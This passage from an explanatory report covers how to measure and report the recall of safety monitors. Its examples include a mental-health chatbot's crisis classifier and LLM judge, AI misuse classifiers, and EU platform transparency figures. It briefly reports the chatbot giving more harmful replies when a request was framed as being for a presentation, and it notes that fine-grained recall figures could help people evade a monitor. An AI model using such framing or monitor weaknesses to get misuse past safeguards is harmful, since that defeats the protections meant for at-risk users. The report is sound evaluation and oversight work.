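But the 60% estimate may be too low. A recall of 60% would mean that at most about a quarter of the 456 catches were real. In December, clinicians confirmed risk in half of the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier missed, and the share should be higher among conversations that both flagged. If half of the 456 were real, the classifier's recall would be about 74%, and finding only six at-risk conversations in a sample of 600 would not be surprising. The sample's readers may also have defined risk more narrowly than the clinicians did in the main audit. A recall of 60% to 75% fits the evidence better than 87% does.

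The revised paper doesn't report whether the classifier flagged the six sampled cases. Those six results would have been the audit's only direct measurement of recall on a random sample, though a very rough one.

### A share of what?

The number of known system failures is three, but the failure rate depends on what the evaluator divides it by.

| Divide three failures by | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
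| 20,000 conversations | 0.015% | Known failures as a share of all traffic |
| 800 judge flags | 0.38% | A mixture, since many of the 800 were not at risk |
| About 200 at-risk conversations | 1.5% | Known failures as a share of at-risk conversations |
| 80 confirmed classifier misses | 3.75% | How often the chatbot also failed |

The audit's headline failure rate is 0.38%, but its denominator includes 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that they never read. Stamatis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on the real rate because the judge may have missed some failures. The 0.015% rate is certainly a lower bound, since finding more failures can only raise it. A rate among at-risk conversations could be too high or too low, because the judge may also have missed at-risk conversations in which the user did get resources. The 0.38% is still probably too low, because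 the random sample suggests far fewer than 800 at-risk conversations.

Measuring how well a system protects users at risk requires the share of at-risk conversations in which it fails. Failures as a share of all conversations can be low even when that rate is high. If Ash had no safeguards and never gave anyone crisis resources, it would still fail in only about 1% of all conversations, because only about 1% are at risk.

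The same problem affects the random sample of 600. The judge had flagged all six at-risk conversations in the sample, and all six users received crisis resources. The revised paper applies the rule of three (3 / 600) to zero failures in 600 and gets an upper bound of 0.5%. But this is a share of all conversations, so it would allow up to 100 failures in 20,000, which is half of the about 200 at-risk conversations in total.

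Only six of the 600 conversations are at-risk, so the system's failure rate on at-risk conversations has to be estimated from those six. If none of them is a failure, the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0% to 46%. The other 594 conversations help to estimate how common risk is, but not how the system responds to it. The judge's perfect score on the six is just as uncertain, since its true recall could be as low as 54%.

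The audit also reports no failures for suicide risk in 20,000 conversations, but most of those conversations had nothing to do with suicide. If 40 of the 80 confirmed cases involved suicide, zero failures among them would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9% in such cases.

Different denominators also weaken one of the paper's main conclusions, that failure rates were far higher on published test sets than in real use. In one test, Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and to 10% after the researchers added that the request was for a presentation. Every prompt in that test was risky, while most real conversations aren't. The researchers also tested the chatbot without the classifier and counted harmful replies, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources. Real use may well be safer than the tests suggest, but comparing these rates can't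 show that it is.

### How many more labels

The upper limit on the failure rate falls as the random sample takes in more at-risk conversations. If 1% of conversations are at risk and the evaluator finds no failures, the requirements are:

| Highest plausible failure rate among at-risk conversations | At-risk conversations needed | Random conversations to read |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 6 | 600 |
| 20% | 17 | 1,700 |
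| 10% | 36 | 3,600 |
| 5% | 72 | 7,200 |

Lowering the limit to 20% would therefore take about 1,100 more labels, and lowering it to 10% would take about 3,000. A single failure among the 36 cases would raise the limit to about 15%, so the evaluator should plan for more labels. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (2023) provides tables for medical studies, calculated with the same kind of exact interval, but the lowest prevalence it lists is 5%. At 1%, finding the same number of positive cases requires reading five times as many conversations.

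Reading 3,000 conversations is nearly nine times what the clinicians read in the main audit. It would be more efficient to draw all 3,000 from the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag, because clinicians have already read many of the flagged ones. If they found no risk in any of the 3,000, at most about 19 of the 19,200 would be at risk. Even if the system had failed in all 19, it would have 22 failures in roughly 220 at-risk conversations, or 10%. This is the same limit as before, but it already includes the three known failures among the conversations the judge flagged, so they can't raise it.

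### What to copy and what to change

The basic design is worth copying. The conversations were a random sample of real use among users who consented. Running the judge four times and treating a single vote as enough to flag a conversation, as in September, gives subtle cases more chances to reach a clinician. The two clinicians agreed on 97% of the conversations they read. Stamatis and colleagues describe each of the three failures and publish the judge's full instructions, which lets outsiders look for gaps.

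Those instructions have gaps. They tell the judge not to flag a user who is resisting urges to self-harm and has ways of coping, and to treat a user's explicit promise not to act as strong evidence against flagging. But Insel points out that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when asked. The judge could therefore follow its instructions correctly and still miss a user who hides a serious risk in this way. If the classifier has learned similar rules, it will be prone to the same mistake.

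The instructions also state that the classifier had not flagged the conversation. This was false for at least 456 of the 20,000 conversations the judge read, and it could have made the judge less willing to flag. An evaluator should leave the classifier's decision out of the instructions.

Four other changes would make the results more informative:

- **Read some of the classifier's catches.** A random 100 of the 456 would show what share were real to within about 9 percentage points. If half were, the classifier's recall in the judge's pool would be between about 70% and 77%. No other hundred labels would add as much. The same reading would show how often the chatbot responds well when the classifier has also noticed the risk.
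- **Keep one threshold for the judge.** If clinicians can't read every conversation with one or two votes, they can read a random share of them and give each confirmed case extra weight.
- **Hide the chatbot's replies at first.** Clinicians who can see that the chatbot offered no hotline number may be more inclined to decide that the user wasn't at risk. They could judge the user's messages alone and then check the response.
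- **Record what each layer did in every at-risk conversation.** The evaluator can then calculate recall for the classifier, for the chatbot and for the two together, and can repeat the calculation when Slingshot updates either one.

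## Reporting a recall figure that others can check

Stamatis and colleagues published their counts, so readers of the Ash audit could work out less flattering figures than the headline one. Readers can't do this when a company publishes only a percentage. The table lists what should accompany a recall figure, with examples from earlier sections of how much each item can matter.

| What to report | How much it can matter |
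|---|---|
| Population, period and unit (conversations, users or views) | One monitor had 60% recall by posts and 27% by views |
| Policy version and treatment of borderline cases | A's recall is 68% on a strict reading and 44% on a broad one |
| Monitor version and threshold, and whether anyone tuned them on these labels | Tuning on the test data added 6 points in small medical samples |
| How the evaluator chose items to label, with inclusion probabilities | A scores 80% on a pool of flags, but its true recall is 60% |
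| Number of harmful cases found by each route | Of 604 cases found for A, only 4 say anything about its misses |
| Treatment of unjudged items | C's precision is 22.5% if they count as harmless and 50% if dropped |
| Who labeled the items, and their error rates | A judge that was right about 99.9% of unflagged conversations made A's recall look like 31% instead of 60% |
| Interval and the method behind it | The textbook formula can give 100% plus or minus zero |
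| Results by category and severity | C catches 8% more harm than A, but a third less of the most severe |

Counts are more useful than ratios because, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* points out, readers can calculate every common measure from the numbers of catches, misses, false flags and correctly ignored items. If any of these numbers are estimated, the evaluator should also give the sample counts used.

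### Monitor A, before and after

A company could truthfully compute the following figure from the conversations that A or B flagged:

> Monitor A detects 80% of harmful conversations.

A checkable version, with invented details, would be:

> In September 2026, monitor A (version 3, threshold 0.8) screened 1,000,000 conversations and flagged 2,000. Reviewers applied version 5 of our misuse policy. They labeled every flagged conversation and found 600 harmful ones. They also labeled a simple random sample of 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and found 4 harmful ones, which implies about 400 misses among all unflagged conversations. We estimate recall at 60%, with an exact 95% interval of 37% to 85%. Four misses are too few to estimate recall by category. A second reviewer confirmed the four misses, and reviewers recognized all 50 known harmful conversations that we mixed into the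 sample. Nobody used these labels to tune A.

The second version is less impressive, but readers can redo the arithmetic and dispute particular steps. For example, they might argue that the 50 known cases were easier to recognize than A's real misses. If reviewers overlook half of the harmful conversations A missed, A has about 800 misses and its recall is 43%.

A company without a random sample can still publish an honest figure if it says what it measured. For example, it can accurately report that A caught 80% of the harmful conversations that A or B flagged, or that A's recall is at most 86%, based on confirmed user reports.

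### Figures for misuse monitors

AI developers often describe their safeguards in words, which can't replace a recall figure. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it wrote that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger its classifiers. Users can expect false flags from this, but they can't tell how much misuse gets through. A cautious threshold gives higher recall than a lax one on the same monitor, and recall could still be 30% or 95%. (Anthropic refers readers to the model's system card and a risk report for its evaluations of the safeguards.)

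Anyone reporting a recall figure also has to name the product it covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later 5.1 release describes one model in two configurations, Fable and Mythos, with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Recall measured on Fable's traffic wouldn't apply to Mythos, because the safeguards differ and the requests probably do too.

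Alfano and colleagues report detailed figures for the cyber-misuse monitor they tested, including separate recall for deployment traces (72.7%, against 80.2% overall). The test set has roughly 1,500 harmful deployment traces, so sampling error is only about 2 points either way. Nearly all the doubt comes from how the deployment traces were selected and how much harm the judge missed. A fair headline would be "73% of the harmful deployment traces in our test set, as labeled by a language model" rather than "80% of cyber misuse".

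### What EU law requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have to break the indicators down by official language.

Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall on legal as well as statistical grounds. They point out that the EU's AI Act uses the word "accuracy", but that the expert guidelines that influenced it describe accuracy as only one measure, which may not suit every application. It doesn't suit moderation, where a filter that removes almost nothing can be 99% accurate. Precision and recall also correspond to rights that have to be balanced under the Digital Services Act. A false flag interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and a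 miss can leave discriminatory content online. An F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would hide whether a platform moderates too much or too little.

Under their reading, a platform could measure recall against the law or against its own rules, and it could test on all visible content or only on content that users have reported. Wei and colleagues prefer to leave the test set flexible because platforms differ so much. But the choice of test set alone can change the result considerably. Monitor A catches 75% of reported cases and 60% of all cases.

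*Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes a worse possibility, in which a platform defines accuracy as the share of its decisions that users didn't get overturned on appeal. This figure is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure misses, and the platform can improve it by granting fewer appeals.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets new reporting templates that require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each classifier and to describe the method. Platforms must also report a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of views. The optional indicators include the "false omission rate", another name for the elusion rate. If a platform published this rate along with the number of unflagged items and the number of violating items it caught, anyone could calculate recall.

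The wording is still a problem because the instructions refer to recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on content that the system didn't remove. Taken literally, the phrase describes a figure that would always be 100%. The instructions for these fields also don't require a sample size or a confidence interval. Davy complains in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the implementing rules didn't change how metrics are defined. The rules do name precision and recall, but each platform still decides how to count, so much of his complaint is still valid.

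### The first reports under the new templates

Platforms published the first standardized reports in February 2026, according to the European Commission. They cover July to December 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the overall figures from eight social networks. The recall figures for user content ranged from 0.15% to nearly 99%.

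The three measures together reveal something about the test data. If a platform calculated all of them on the same items, then

harmful share of the items = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

The numerator is the share of items that the system got wrong. The denominator is the total number of errors (misses plus false flags) divided by the number of harmful items. The last column below shows the result of this formula for the published figures.

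| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
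| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

(The limits for Facebook and Instagram assume that they rounded accuracy to the nearest percent.)

In the first four rows, harm is fairly rare, as it would be in ordinary traffic, and recall is 87% or lower. In the next four, most items are harmful and recall is at least 93%. These last four rows probably describe content that somebody had already found or suspected, so their figures resemble pooled recall. Facebook's 52% is much lower than TikTok's 93.8%, but it may come from a much more demanding test.

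Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because 94% precision and 95% recall would require an accuracy of at least 90%. The figures may be averages over several classifiers, or come from different samples. Averaging could distort the implied shares for other platforms too, so those shares are only rough indications of what the test data contained.

Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same number as its recall. If "all violating content" means all that TikTok found, the figure is the share of TikTok's enforcement that was automated, and it excludes the violations TikTok missed.

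YouTube's 0.15% is just as hard to interpret. Its automated systems may miss nearly everything, or YouTube may count only a narrow class of automatic removals as catches. Its accuracy is 98.9% under either explanation, which shows why Wei and colleagues didn't want platforms to report accuracy alone.

Outsiders would have trouble reproducing these figures from other records. Platforms also file a record of each moderation decision in a public EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, Facebook's two totals differed by about 7%. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on user content, but the database contained only 170,000. X reported recall of nearly 99% for automated moderation but marked almost all its decisions in the database as not automated.

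The breakdowns by language were also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, which can hide poor recall in a minority language. Even complete breakdowns wouldn't make platforms comparable, because each defines categories such as hate speech in its own policies, as Maynard points out in *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View*.

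### A minimum disclosure profile

Platforms have to disclose results, but the Act doesn't require them to set a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues, the Meta researchers behind *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, argue that nobody can therefore show that a platform fell short. They propose that a published account should contain at least:

1. The policy area, market, language, product, enforcement route and dates it covers.
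2. The number of enforcement decisions, and how many of them users could appeal.
3. The number of decisions reversed on appeal, and the number of confirmed misses.
4. A target set in advance and independently of appeal results, with its date and whether it applies to this period or is a long-run goal.
5. The source of every accuracy figure: a sample, complaint records or mere assertion.
6. The assumed share of reversals and confirmed misses that are themselves mistaken, and how large it would have to be to overturn the finding.
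7. A rule, fixed in advance, for when the data are too thin for the check to detect a problem.
8. The outcome: a finding, no finding, or uninformative.

The last distinction matters because a platform that receives hardly any reports shouldn't get credit for having few confirmed misses. The fourth item is the main addition to current practice. Agarwal and colleagues say that the profile requires only quantities that platforms already compute.

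They also point out that a platform that can miss a target has a reason to set an easy one, so they would require it to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change. A platform could also meet its target by redefining the population instead of improving its monitor, so it should fix and publish the population along with the target.

Setting separate targets for every policy and language would require a lot of labeling. Ten policies in 24 languages make 240 combinations, and a sample of 10,000 for each would take 2.4 million labels. Agarwal and colleagues would require targets only where there is enough data, and have platforms report what share of combinations they cover. This is practical, but it exempts small languages and rare harms, where monitors may be weakest. Confirmed misses can provide some evidence in those cases, since even a few lower the upper bound on recall.

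Finally, they oppose prescribing a single method, because regulators might choose a bad one and everyone would be stuck with it. The first standardized reports show the drawback of leaving the method open. Regulators could allow any method and still require the raw counts and the share of the test set that is harmful, which would have made the table above unnecessary.

The profile can show that a platform misses its target, but it can't show that recall is high. A monitor with 5% recall could meet all eight requirements and produce no finding if users filed few reports.

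### The case against publishing more

Companies have argued that ambiguous cases make these measures misleading. According to Davy, Facebook argued this after an expert group it had commissioned recommended in 2019 that it publish precision and recall, although it already used such measures internally. Ambiguity is a real difficulty, but a company can handle it by publishing two recall figures, one under a strict reading of its policy and one under a broad reading.

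Privacy is a more serious objection. To find four of A's misses, reviewers have to read 9,996 harmless conversations, many of them probably personal. This is an objection to taking the sample, not to publishing counts from one that reviewers have already read. A company can reduce the intrusion by removing names, restricting where reviewers can open the conversations, and using one sample to evaluate several monitors. It can also sample only users who have agreed to research, as the Ash audit did, but people planning misuse may be less likely to agree. Sampling also requires that the company hasn't deleted the conversations. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. That gives an evaluator time to draw a sample, but it doesn't settle whether people should read it.

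Labeling can also harm reviewers, who may have to read disturbing material. Checking A's flags exposes them to 600 harmful conversations, and the random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations adds only about four. The stratified design described earlier would add about 80 because it favors suspicious conversations. The EU templates already require platforms to describe the mental and physical support they give moderators.

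The remaining worry is that detailed results could help people evade a monitor. An overall recall of 60% is little help to them because it doesn't reveal which 40% of harmful cases the monitor misses. Recall by wording, language or type of request is much more useful to an attacker, but outsiders also need it to spot a neglected kind of harm. A company could publish recall for broad categories now and for finer ones after it has fixed the gaps. It could also publish ranges, although A's interval of 37% to 85% is already wide enough to address most concerns about secrecy.

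An independent auditor could see the results that a company does not publish. According to the consultancy KPMG, very large platforms already have to undergo a yearly external audit of their compliance with the Digital Services Act. To verify recall, auditors would have to draw their own sample of unflagged items, or at least relabel part of the company's, because a company can fill in the template correctly and still report a meaningless figure. The auditors could then publish their interval for overall recall and list the categories whose results the company asked them to withhold.
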